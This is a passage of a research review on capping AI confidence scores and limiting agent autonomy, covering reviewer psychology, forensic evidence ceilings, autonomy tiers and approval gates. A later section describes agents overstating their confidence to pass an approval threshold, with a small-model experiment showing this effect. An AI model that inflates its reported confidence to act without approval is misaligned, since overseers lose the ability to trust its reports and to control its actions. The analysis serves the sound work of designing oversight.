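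These results are about the reader's own interests, which may differ from her employer's. Suppose the reviewer acts as if a wrong payment costs £1,000, but it costs the insurer £10,000. If her cut-off is 95%, the cap makes her open 300 more files, which costs £15,000 and prevents three errors worth £30,000, so the insurer gains £15,000. But if her cut-off is 93%, the same cap saves only £21,000 in checking and lets through 30 more errors, which cost £300,000. The insurer would need to know her cut-off quite accurately before it could safely use a cap to correct her incentives.

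The results also don't rule out benefits for people who reason imperfectly. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) uses the same theory to argue that less informative scores can improve the decisions of loan officers who depart from Bayes' rule.

### When people fail to undo the cap

If nobody tells the reviewer about the cap, she has no reason at first to doubt that 90% means 90%. Even if she knows about it, she may not correct for it enough. The experiments closest to clipping are in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments* (Feiler, 2012). In the first, 108 undergraduates who had all taken a statistics course estimated the average demand for a newspaper from its sales, which could never exceed the number of copies in stock. When the paper sold out, participants saw the stock figure and were told that demand might have been higher, so they knew exactly which numbers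 the ceiling had affected.

The true average was 575 copies. Participants' average estimate was 568 when the ceiling hid the top quarter of demand, 548 when it hid the top half, and 530 when it hid the top three-quarters. Their estimates didn't improve over 30 rounds, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. A standard statistical correction, applied to the same data, gave estimates close to the truth.

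Participants partly corrected for the ceiling. In the most heavily censored condition, simply averaging the sales figures would have given about 490, so they corrected for a little under half of the distortion. If the claims reviewer did the same, she would read 90% as about 92%. With a cut-off of 93%, she would still check every claim, as supporters of the cap want, whereas the ideal reader would stop checking 600 of them.

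Estimating newspaper demand is a different task from interpreting a probability, and the participants never learned what demand was on days when newspapers sold out. But the bias may well occur at work too. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes how people using an automated ordering system can mistake sales for demand after a product sells out. They then think the system's next proposal is too high and order less, even though selling out is a reason to order more.

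People do much better when they find out immediately whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them. For one group, the AI understated its confidence so heavily that the best strategy was to accept any answer given with more than 25% confidence.

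One group's AI understated its confidence, and nobody told participants that the scores were too low. Their accuracy still rose from 62% in the first ten of 50 trials to 88% in the last ten. A group whose AI didn't understate its confidence finished at 86%. Li and Steyvers also fitted a model of what participants believed at each stage. Its average estimates imply that someone in the first group who saw a 50% confidence score took it to mean about 64% at the start and 92% at the end.

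This is the best evidence that people can correct for a lowered score, but it applies more to rescaling than to clipping, because the understated scores still ranked the answers. The task was also unusually easy to learn from, because the AI was wrong half the time and its scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have been correct on 97% of trials.

A claims reviewer would learn much more slowly, because she has to tell 90% from 94.5%. If she took the number literally, she would expect five errors in 50 claims showing 90%, but on average she would find 2.75. A system that was right 90% of the time would make three or fewer errors in 50 claims about a quarter of the time, so she could easily put the difference down to luck. After 200 claims she would have seen about 11 errors instead of 20, and a system that was right 90% of the time would make that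 few only about 2% of the time. Someone who handles a few claims a week might need a year or more to see 200 claims.

She also needs to know how the claims turned out. If she pays one without opening the file, she may never learn that the payment was a mistake. But if the cap works as its supporters hope, she opens every file marked 90% and sees how rarely the system is wrong. She would then have the experience she needs to stop believing the capped score.

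Seeing outcomes may not be enough if someone doesn't have to act on them. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) had 60 participants watch pairs of advisers answer 120 questions and showed them the right answer each time. The advisers were fictitious, but participants believed they were other people doing the task. Participants then placed 60 bets, without feedback, on questions where the advisers disagreed.

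In one condition, the two advisers were equally accurate but one was underconfident, so participants should sometimes have backed that adviser even when the other sounded surer. Their choices didn't follow this pattern, although an adviser's calibration did have some influence. It's hard to say why they did worse than Li and Steyvers' participants, but they had to track two advisers at once and got no feedback on their own decisions.

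The simplest version of the theory also assumes that reading the score takes no effort. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the receiver must make an effort to take in the information, so the choice of display affects both whether she pays attention and what she decides. Censoring high values can still be the sender's best strategy. But a clipped score might get less attention, since a busy reviewer has little reason to look at a column that shows 90% for most claims.

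### What should happen over time

The argument that a cap preserves healthy doubt implies that its effect should last. But if reviewers undo the cap, its effect should fade as they gain experience, and much faster if somebody tells them what the capped number means. Under rescaling, they should go back to checking as much as they did without a cap. Under clipping, they should eventually act on 94.5%, so a reviewer with a cut-off of 93% should check less than she would have with the true scores.

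If the effect fades, people may have worked out what the number means, or they may just have stopped noticing it, as the students in Skitka's experiment may have done with the word "Verify". A reviewer who has learned to read the scores should keep checking claims marked 80% while checking fewer of those marked 90%, whereas one who has stopped looking would probably check fewer of both. Explaining the cap offers another test, because it should change an attentive reviewer's behaviour immediately, before she has had time to get bored.

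Researchers could tell half the participants in an experiment how often claims at the cap are right, then follow both groups over several hundred claims with known outcomes. A single short session with no feedback would mostly measure how people respond to a number they haven't yet learned to interpret, and could make a cap look more effective than it would be after a month of use at work.

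## The case for showing only what the evidence supports

Another view is that the score should report how often the system is right, no higher or lower than the evidence supports, and shouldn't be used to manage the reviewer's attention. On this view, a 90% cap is wrong for a system that has been right 99% of the time. A 99% score is just as wrong if the system has been tested on only twenty claims, so a ceiling is sometimes needed here too.

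Statisticians can use scoring rules to penalize both overstated and understated confidence. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score only if she reports the probability she believes. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) uses such rules to rank methods of weighing forensic evidence. One such rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome. A system that is right 99% of the time has an average penalty of 0.0099 per case if it shows 99% and 0.0180 if it shows 90%, a difference of 0.0081. A system that is right 90% of the time adds the same 0.0081 to its average penalty if it shows 99%. The logarithmic rule, which Metaculus uses, penalizes that overstatement about twice as much as the understatement. Both rules therefore penalize both errors, but they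 differ in how heavily they weight one relative to the other.

### What understatement costs

Suppose a system is right in 98% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 90%. Over 1,000 cases, the system makes 20 errors, while the reviewer makes 100 if she always keeps her own answer.

A 90% cap makes this easier. Suppose that every case is a choice between paying and refusing, and that her errors are independent of the system's. The two will disagree on 116 cases, and the system will be right on 98 of them. If she knew its true accuracy, she would side with it. But the screen shows 90% for every case, and she is right 90% of the time herself, so she has no reason to favor either answer. If she picks at random, she will get 58 of the 116 wrong, plus the two cases that both she and the system get wrong. That makes 60 errors, three times as many as the system makes alone.

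Supporters of a cap would answer that they want her to open the file rather than guess. If opening the file always revealed the right answer, checking the 116 disagreements would leave only two errors, far fewer than she or the system would make alone. But the insurer could get the same result by telling her to open the file whenever she disagrees with the system, while still showing her the true score. The cap does harm when people respond to it by rejecting good advice without checking.

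### Whether a capped score is dishonest

There is also a moral objection, though it doesn't seem to have its own literature. If the designers believe a recommendation is 99% likely to be right and the screen shows 90%, they are telling the reviewer something they think is false in order to influence her, even though she has to answer for the payment.

Disclosing a cap answers the objection that it deceives people, but it may also remove the cap's benefit. If a note on the screen explains that 90% means "90% or more", the display is accurate, just less precise than it could be. However, a designer who needs users to take 90% literally can't also claim to have been open with them. A disclosed cap could still have some effect, since people may know about a ceiling and not fully correct for it, as in Feiler's newspaper experiment. But a cap that works only because people are bad at correcting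 for it isn't much more honest than a hidden one.

A different defence is that the belief a number creates matters more than the number itself. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) use prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are. With the values they use, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore raised the high numbers and lowered the low ones so that the probabilities people perceived should match the true ones, and tested this on rain forecasts and loan approvals. People's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely with the adjusted numbers than with accurate ones, but they didn't report more trust in the model.

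This is an argument for changing the displayed numbers, but against capping them. By the same formula, a displayed 99% already feels like 95%, so a designer who wanted people to form the right belief would have to raise high scores. However, the rain experiment had only 30 people for each version of the forecast, and people who follow a model closely also follow its mistakes.

### How many tests a high score needs

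Insisting on accuracy also rules out high scores that nobody has earned. Suppose the insurer tests the system on n claims, picked at random from the kind it will handle, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the error rate were any higher than this, a clean run would be less than 5% likely. To support a score of 99%, the insurer therefore needs about 300 tests without an error, and to support 99.9% it needs about 3,000.

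| Tests, all without error | Upper bound on error rate | Highest score they support | A fixed 90% cap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% | too high |
| 29 | 9.8% | 90.2% | about right |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.0% | too low |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | too low |

By this standard, a 90% cap suits a system that has passed 29 tests and hardly any other.

Real systems make errors, which lower the limit. In the insurer's best group, the system made 3 errors in 300 claims. The best estimate of its accuracy there is 99%, but the upper bound on the error rate is 2.6%, so the evidence supports only "at least 97.4%". If the system made 30 errors in 3,000 claims, the estimate would stay at 99%, but the supported figure would rise to 98.6%.

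The 95% level is a convention, and *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* (2016) points out that any choice between 95% and 99% here is arbitrary. At the 99% level the bound is about 4.6/n, so the insurer would need 460 clean tests instead of 300 before it could show a score of 99%.

People also disagree about whether to show a bound at all. A bound is deliberately low, which is in tension with the idea that a score should be neither too high nor too low. In a similar debate about forensic evidence, Slooten and Berger argue in *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"* that more data might change the expert's number, but that this doesn't give the present number an uncertainty of its own. Someone who agrees with them would show a single best estimate. If she started by treating every error rate as equally likely, then after n tests without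 an error she would estimate the chance that the next answer is right as (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 99.7% after 300 tests, compared with 99.0% for the bound. After ten tests it is only 91.7%, so a short test can't justify a very high score on either approach.

### When conditions change

The bound covers only cases like the ones in the test. Suppose the insurer tested the system on 3,000 motor claims without finding an error, and flood claims then come to make up 5% of the total. Nobody has tested the system on flood claims, so in the worst case it gets all of them wrong. The overall error rate could then be as high as 5.1%, so the supported score falls from 99.9% to 94.9%. Testing more motor claims can't raise the score above 95%.

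A system can perform much worse on new material. In *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, Guo, Li and Tang (2026) trained software to detect faked faces. Given one real and one fake image from the collection it was trained on, the software gave the fake the higher score 98.3% of the time. On five sets of images from elsewhere, it did so between 62.1% and 78.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

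The conditions can also change when people change how they make decisions. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) uses test data on fingerprint examiners to estimate that they are about 500 times as likely to declare a match when two prints come from the same finger as when they don't. If the examiners became somewhat more willing to declare matches, the figure would fall to 38.7. An expert who still quoted 500 would then be overstating the evidence, even though the prints and the published test results hadn't changed. Similarly, an insurer that retrains its system should restart its count of clean tests unless it can show that the old ones still apply.

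### How forensic scientists limit their numbers

Forensic scientists have argued about this problem for years, because an overstated number can help convict an innocent person. They usually express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither hypothesis.

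A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, not the probability that the conclusion is right. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) gives the example of a bullet that could have come from any of 100,000 guns. A ratio of 10,000 in favour of one gun raises the odds that it fired the bullet from 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 10. A limit on the ratio therefore restricts what the expert says about the evidence, but the court can still become more or less certain for other reasons, whereas a cap on displayed confidence limits the stated certainty of the conclusion itself.

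Very large ratios depend on rare cases, where data are scarcest. Morrison and Poh (2018), in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, describe a case about which of two sisters had made a phone call. The analysts had five recordings of each sister. When tested on these recordings, a standard statistical model gave ratios as high as 3 × 10⁴⁰, far larger than ten samples of speech can justify.

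One remedy is a cap that the data determine, which Vergeer and colleagues proposed in 2016. Suppose the model has correctly sorted n recordings of each sister. The method adds one imaginary recording of each that the model gets badly wrong, and asks whether the model would still be worth using. Someone who attributes a call to the elder sister only when the ratio is above L is treating a false accusation as L times as bad as a missed one. With the imaginary errors included, the model makes each of these mistakes once in n + 1 recordings. If always clearing the elder sister has a loss of 1, using the model has a loss of

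(1 + L) / (n + 1),

which is below 1 only if L is less than n. With five recordings of each sister, the cap is therefore 5.

Morrison and Poh compared this cap with two methods that shrink every ratio towards 1. The Bayesian method starts from very weak assumptions about how the voices vary, so its estimates stay close to 1 until there are plenty of recordings. Regularised regression adds made-up neutral data, here with the weight of five recordings, and these data have less influence as real data accumulate.

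| Method | Disputed call (ratio for the younger sister) | Most extreme test recording (ratio for the elder) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Bayesian shrinkage | 2,439 | 4,876 |
| Cap set by the data | 5 | 5 |
| Regularised regression | 4.6 | 9.6 |

The cap gives both recordings a ratio of 5, which hides the difference between them, just as clipping does on the insurer's screen. Morrison and Poh prefer regression partly because it keeps some of that difference, and partly because the Bayesian ratios still looked too large for so little data.

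They acknowledge that shrinking the ratios for glass fragments raised a standard penalty for inaccuracy from 0.021 to 0.104, and they later thought they had shrunk the ratios too much. They accept some loss of accuracy because overstated evidence does more harm in court than understated evidence. An insurer has less reason to make that trade, since it loses money when its staff ignore good advice as well as when they follow bad advice.

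Guo and colleagues applied the same kind of data-based cap to their deepfake detector. Some of its raw ratios were close to 10¹⁰, and the cap cut these to about 98. The cap and the matching lower limit together affected 35.7% of the images. Guo and colleagues kept the limits from the original collection when they moved on to the unfamiliar ones. A data-based cap is justified only for data like those used to set it, so a ratio of 98 that the original collection supported may be far too high for images on which the detector does little better than guess.

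### The British limit on DNA evidence

Britain has used a fixed ceiling for DNA evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *The use of allele frequency databases to assign a likelihood ratio* (2026) recommends that laboratories report any likelihood ratio above one billion as "at least one billion" or "in excess of one billion". This is usually a large understatement. *Consideration of the probative value of single donor 15-plex STR profiles*, by Hopwood, Puch-Solis and colleagues, and a follow-up put the lowest ratio for a full match on modern tests at around 10¹², a thousand times the cap.

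According to *The Problem of Probabilistic Genotyping*, a page by the forensic consultancy The Forensic Institute, Britain introduced the ceiling to ensure confidence in the calculations, and the United States didn't follow. One reason to want a ceiling is that scientists calculate how rare a full profile is and have never observed it directly. They multiply together the frequencies of its parts, using samples that range from 1,275 people for the white population to 55 for the Middle Eastern and North African one. By the 3/n rule, they would need three billion comparisons without a match to show directly that chance matches happen no more than once in a billion comparisons.

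Even a billion may be too high a ceiling once the chance of a mistaken match is counted. *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition*, a set of conference slides, notes that a juror could reasonably think a laboratory or handling error much more likely than a coincidence. If sample mix-ups at a laboratory produced a false match once in 10,000 cases, a match would support a ratio of about 10,000, however rare the profile. A ceiling based on the evidence would then depend on tests of the laboratory, unlike the ceiling of a billion.

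The Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance*, last updated in 2024, kept "in the order of 1 in 1 billion" as the highest figure an expert could quote. The 2026 guidance changed the preferred wording to "at least" because the true ratio may be many times larger. This answers the honesty objection while keeping the cap, since a ratio of a trillion is "at least one billion" but not "in the order of one billion".

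The fixed ceiling also caused an overstatement. Laboratories could quote the maximum of a billion for any full match without calculating the ratio, because the ratio was expected to be higher than that every time. But on an older test that looks at ten places in the DNA, the most common profile among East and Southeast Asian people has a ratio of only 550 million to 663 million. The Regulator now tells laboratories to calculate the ratio in these cases. An insurer that printed 90% on every claim to save trouble would likewise overstate its confidence in its weaker recommendations.

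The 2026 guidance also includes a limit that loosens as scientists collect more data, unlike the fixed limit of one billion. If a suspect has a genetic variant that nobody in the database has, its estimated frequency would be zero and the ratio would be infinite. One accepted solution is to treat the variant as having a frequency of at least 5/(2N), where N is the number of people in the database. This minimum is 2.5% with 100 people and 0.25% with 1,000, so a larger database allows a higher ratio.

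### Whether the ceiling should move

A ceiling that moves with the test data fits the principle better. A new system can show only a low score, a well-tested one can show a high score, and the ceiling drops when conditions change. But somebody has to run the tests, know the right answers and notice when the old results no longer apply. At £20 a file, 300 tests cost the insurer £6,000 and 3,000 cost £60,000. A vendor could also raise its own ceiling by testing on easy claims. Morrison and Poh warn that anyone using their method should choose the settings before looking at the data and leave them alone afterwards, and the same applies here.

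A fixed cap needs no test records, and nobody can inflate it. It also leaves some margin for surprises. In the flood example, 90% is still below the worst-case figure of 94.9%. But the margin doesn't depend on the size of the surprise. If floods made up 15% of claims, the system's accuracy could be as low as 85% while the screen still showed 90%.

The insurer may not need many tests. When a check costs £20, the reviewer's break-even score is 98%. Supporting that score takes 149 clean tests, which cost about £3,000. Running 3,000 tests would allow the screen to show a higher score but wouldn't change what she ought to do. The tests would have to come from the group of claims that gets the high score, since a good record across all claims could hide a poor record in that group.

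The screen could also show where the number comes from, for example "at least 98%, from 149 tests without an error". *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) argues that what a careful reader can conclude from an expert's opinion depends on the test results behind it, and the same is true of a score. It is less certain that a busy reviewer would use that information. Forensic scientists have presented numbers like these to juries for decades, and *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) found that the research still doesn't settle which form lay people understand best.

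## The case for capping what the system may do

Some designers would cap what the system may do, because that limit works even when nobody reads the score. The insurer could let its system pay small claims without review and send every large one to a reviewer, while showing whatever confidence score the evidence supports.

Firms already limit what capable staff may do. A claims handler may be able to judge a £50,000 claim but still need a manager's signature to pay it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *Separating Capability from Permission* and grade AI agents on two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what the firm allows it to do. The allowed levels run from A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, to A5, where it runs an operation alone within set policies. An agent's ability determines the highest level available to it. The firm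 picks that level or a lower one, depending on how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it. For example, a programmer can usually reverse a coding agent's changes, but nobody can take back a command that a chemical plant has carried out.

Zheng and colleagues, all at ExxonMobil, describe a data-engineering agent that the company gives less autonomy than its abilities would permit. They expect most agents to stay at level A3 or lower, where people still supervise the work. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), several safety-critical organisations also said they limited AI to completing code inside components that people had designed. Another firm, by contrast, let agents work on requirements, code, tests and legal documents. Some varied the limit by task, letting AI write and review code but keeping people in control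 of the overall design.

*The Agentic Company OS* gives each skill its own trust level. During a single call, a sales agent might decide alone whether the caller is a serious prospect, but only draft contract terms for a person to use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates taking part in an action from carrying it out alone. The same agent could be allowed to propose a payment, make it with approval, or make it alone within set limits.

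### A certificate for the highest level

The buyer of an agent can't easily tell how much it will do before it stops to ask. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer, and propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company.

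To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the issuer reviewed the agent again. This resembles the evidence-based ceiling for confidence scores, where old tests stop counting once conditions change.

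Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level by first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, it counts as level 5, the highest. If not, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it passes. A weak agent that can't finish without help could therefore get the same level as a strong one that its developer has told to stop and ask. Upgrading the weak agent's underlying model might take it past its certified level, which is a good reason to require that certificates be renewed.

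*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adds that higher levels should require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. Neither proposal includes a method for choosing the right ceiling for a particular job. Zheng and colleagues criticize Feng and colleagues' levels for this omission and propose using the firm's existing risk assessment.

A certificate also can't restrict an agent unless other software enforces the certified level, and users have to consider requests before approving them. Feng and colleagues judge that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do the same. Capping an agent at level 4 therefore does little to reduce the risk if the user approves everything.

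### A limit on each action

A simpler ceiling applies to the size of each action. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose it for agents that deal with customers, for example by issuing refunds or changing credit limits. If v is the size of an action and κ is the limit for that agent, the agent may act alone only when

v ≤ κ.

A person must approve any action larger than the agent's limit, however confident the agent is. Its confidence can be high even when it is wrong, for instance when it takes an ambiguous message as permission to do something the customer didn't want. The firm rates actions without a price, such as suspending an account, on its own severity scale. People outside the team that built the agent set and review the limits, and they set lower limits for agents with more freedom to act.

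In the insurer's examples so far, every wrong payment has lost £1,000. Suppose instead that claims vary in size, a wrong payment loses the full amount of the claim, and a check still costs £20. The table compares a confidence gate with a limit on claim size.

| Claim | Confidence | Average loss if nobody checks | Gate at 0.95 | Limit of £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | 0.80 | £40 | reviewer | automatic |
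| £200 | 0.99 | £2 | automatic | automatic |
| £50,000 | 0.80 | £10,000 | reviewer | reviewer |
| £50,000 | 0.99 | £500 | automatic | reviewer |

A check is worth its £20 for every claim here except the £200 one at 0.99. The confidence gate wrongly lets through the large claim at 0.99, which costs the insurer £480 more on average than checking it. The size limit wrongly lets through the small claim at 0.80, which costs only £20 more on average. A rule that multiplied the size of the claim by the chance of error would get all four right but, unlike the size limit, it would fail if the scores were badly wrong.

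A limit on single actions doesn't restrict their total, so Aldridge and Krawciw add a limit on the sum of an agent's actions over a rolling period. If the insurer allows £1,000 per payment and £20,000 per day, the system can lose at most £20,000 a day without a person's approval, even if every payment is wrong. If the agent exceeds the total limit, it can't act independently again until somebody has reviewed its actions. Where several agents use the same model, the firm should also watch their combined total, since one faulty update could affect them all.

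The paper uses past failures to argue for these limits but doesn't test the limits themselves. One example is a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. A limit on payments would prevent that kind of loss only if the firm also treated a promise to a customer as an action with a monetary cost.

### Amazon's tiers

Many designers want to give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes one such scheme. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The score determines the agent's autonomy tier.

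| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | read and list only |
| T2 | 41–70 | write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | execute and modify, with people reviewing anomalies |
| T4 | 91–100 | everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1. To move up, it has to score five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window, but it drops back as soon as its score falls below the bottom of its current tier. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

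T4 starts at 91, but an agent needs a score of 96 to be promoted to it. If a designer capped the trust score at 95, no agent could be promoted to T4. A cap of 90 or 80 would have the same effect, since agents could still be promoted to T3 with a score of 76. An agent already in T4 when the designer introduced a cap of 93 would stay there, because 93 is above T4's lower edge of 91.

The scheme caps only one component of the score, safety, based on the share of an agent's proposals that operators reject. If they reject 30%, safety can't exceed 70. An agent with perfect marks for everything else would then score 94 overall, too low for promotion to T4 but high enough to stay there. If operators rejected 45%, the total would fall only to 91. AWS addresses this by setting a separate minimum for safety that triggers immediate demotion, so high marks elsewhere can't make up for a safety score below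 that minimum. The cap also depends on operators rejecting bad proposals, and it has no effect if they approve everything.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes giving an agent standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks when its reputation is above a threshold, and withdrawing them when its trust measures fall. Zhang and Zhang object to making an agent's track record the only limit on what it may do, because competence doesn't show that it can resist an attacker's instructions. The agent often produces the evidence of its own success, in the same session in which it stands to gain more power. The risk can also change while the agent stays the same, as when a coding task moves from testing a program to releasing it.

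Their solution lets the agent's active permissions grow with its record, but only inside a boundary that the user fixed at the start. If B is the set of effects the user has allowed and P is the set the system proposes to allow now, the agent gets only the effects in both:

P ∩ B.

Only a new grant from the user can change B. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed what users have granted if every action with a protected effect passes through a monitor, the agent can't alter the monitor, and no action does more than the monitor predicts. AWS tries to meet the first two conditions by routing each request through software outside the agent. *KYA* has a related rule that lets firms using the platform tighten its default risk settings but never loosen them.

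### What a score cap does at a gate

Amazon's top tier follows the same pattern as the insurer's gate, where clipping the recorded score either stopped every automatic payment or changed nothing. This holds for any score s, cap c and threshold t. The software records the smaller of s and c, so an action goes ahead without approval only if

min(s, c) ≥ t.

A capped score is the smaller of the original score and the cap, so it reaches t only if both do. A cap below t therefore makes the system always ask, while a cap at or above t doesn't change the routing.

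A designer who wants people to approve every action can write that rule directly. If the rule is written as a score cap, a later change to the threshold could undo it. Say the insurer caps recorded scores at 0.90 and sets its gate at 0.95, so all 1,000 claims go to the reviewer. If a manager later lowers the gate to 0.90 to shorten the queue, the system pays 600 claims automatically, including 33 wrong ones. Without the cap, a gate of 0.95 would have let through only the 300 highest-scoring claims, with 3 errors, but the cap leaves the manager to choose between no automatic payments and 600.

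When a system requires different levels of confidence for different actions, a cap on its confidence blocks only the actions that require more than the cap. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests software that decides which of 15 permissions an agent needs. In its recommended setting, the software must be at least 80% confident to grant the riskiest permissions, 60% for the middle group and 40% for the safest. Capping confidence at 70% would block every automatic grant in the riskiest group and change nothing in the other two. That might be a sensible policy, but a cap at 61% or 79% would have the same effect.

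The thresholds often have little evidence to support them either. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) turns measures of trust, stability and risk into a score that sets one of six levels of authority, and it states that its weights and thresholds are uncalibrated design choices.

A cap can have a more gradual effect if the gate isn't a sharp threshold. *The Agentic Company OS* describes a trust level at which the agent acts while a person checks a sample of what it does. Suppose the insurer checks each claim with a probability of one minus its score, so it checks 20% of claims at 0.80 and 1% of those at 0.99, for a total of 113 checks per 1,000 claims. With a cap at 0.90, the insurer checks at least 10% of every group, which raises the total to 140. The 27 extra checks cost £540 and find only 0.27 errors on average, saving £270 if a wrong payment costs £1,000. But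 the insurer would check 30 of its highest-scoring claims instead of 3, so it would notice much sooner if the system had become less accurate on them.

### Why a gate rewards overstated confidence

So far the score has come from a system with no stake in the result. An agent that reports its own confidence may do better by exaggerating. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that is rewarded both for accurate confidence reports and for acting without approval. If p is its true chance of success, r is the chance it reports and t is the threshold, its payoff is

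−w_C(r − p)² + w_A R, if r ≥ t,

−w_C(r − p)², if r < t.

The squared term is the expected Brier penalty for misstating confidence, without the part that the report can't affect. R is the value of completing the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on accurate reporting and independent action.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success and the threshold is 90%. If it reports 80%, it pays no penalty for misstatement, but it has to wait for approval. If it reports 90%, it pays a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 times w_C and gets to act. With R set to 1, exaggerating pays whenever the weight on autonomy is more than a hundredth of the weight on accuracy. More generally, it pays when

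w_A R > w_C(t − p)².

If w_A R is 4% of w_C, an agent gains by reporting 90% whenever its true chance is between 70% and 90%.

The "trilemma" is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without approval if some of its tasks fall below the threshold. It can wait for a person's approval, overstate its confidence, or switch to an easier task that it can honestly report as safe. Training that favours high-scoring behaviour can produce these responses without the agent planning them. If the threshold is sharp, though, a slight exaggeration brings no benefit, so a training method that moves in small steps may never find an exaggeration large enough to cross it.

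The result requires accurate confidence for each task, not just calibration. If the insurer's system reported its average accuracy of 88.7% on every claim, it would be calibrated, but all 1,000 claims would pass a gate set at 85%.

A cap removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate its confidence only if it is below the threshold for acting alone, which means the agent can never act alone. If the threshold is 90%, an agent capped at 95%, or at exactly 90%, can still exaggerate by reporting 90%.

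A cap can even make the gate easier to beat. Lovén and colleagues show that an overseer who expects exaggeration should set the threshold above the standard she really wants. If her standard is p₀, the best threshold is

t = p₀ + √(w_A R / w_C).

For a standard of 80%, with w_A R at 1% of w_C, the gate requires a report of 90%. Agents between 80% and 90% exaggerate and pass, while those below 80% would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain. The gate therefore admits the agents that meet the standard, even though many of their reports are false.

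This stops working when the threshold would have to exceed 100%. For a standard of 80%, that happens once w_A R is more than 4% of w_C, because (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. With a 90% cap, the overseer can't set the threshold above 90% without closing the gate, so the limit falls to 1% of w_C, because (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The cap therefore reduces the largest reward for autonomy at which the gate still works to a quarter of what it was without the cap.

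A limit on the size of an action doesn't create this incentive, because the agent gains nothing by reporting higher confidence. Lovén and colleagues suggest two other solutions. A separate model, trained only to be accurate, could supply the confidence score, or the overseer could enforce a preset rule that uncertain tasks go to a competent person. With either solution, the agent acts alone less often.

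### Testing the incentive

Lovén and colleagues tested their prediction on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. The model produced up to 32 answers to each task, and the researchers calculated its confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave to the words. A program picked the answer with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier penalty with a bonus for clearing a threshold. The researchers ran 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

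Without the bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With 32 answers and the bonus at four times the weight of the penalty, the average penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. The chosen answers' confidence scores also bunched just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the chosen answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when there was only one answer. Picking among the answers at random gave 19.2%, so the bunching came from the payoff. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Yi families, showed the same pattern.

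This is good evidence about which answers such a payoff favours, but much of the result follows from the experiment's design, because the program chose the answers using the same formula that contains the bonus. The model itself never learned to exaggerate, and no one has yet tested whether ordinary training would teach it to. The experiment also did not include a cap.

They had first asked the model to state its confidence in words. Of the answers the program chose, 93% came with a stated confidence of 100% and the rest with 95%, whether or not they were right. A 90% cap would have changed all of these to 90%, which looks more modest but is no more informative.

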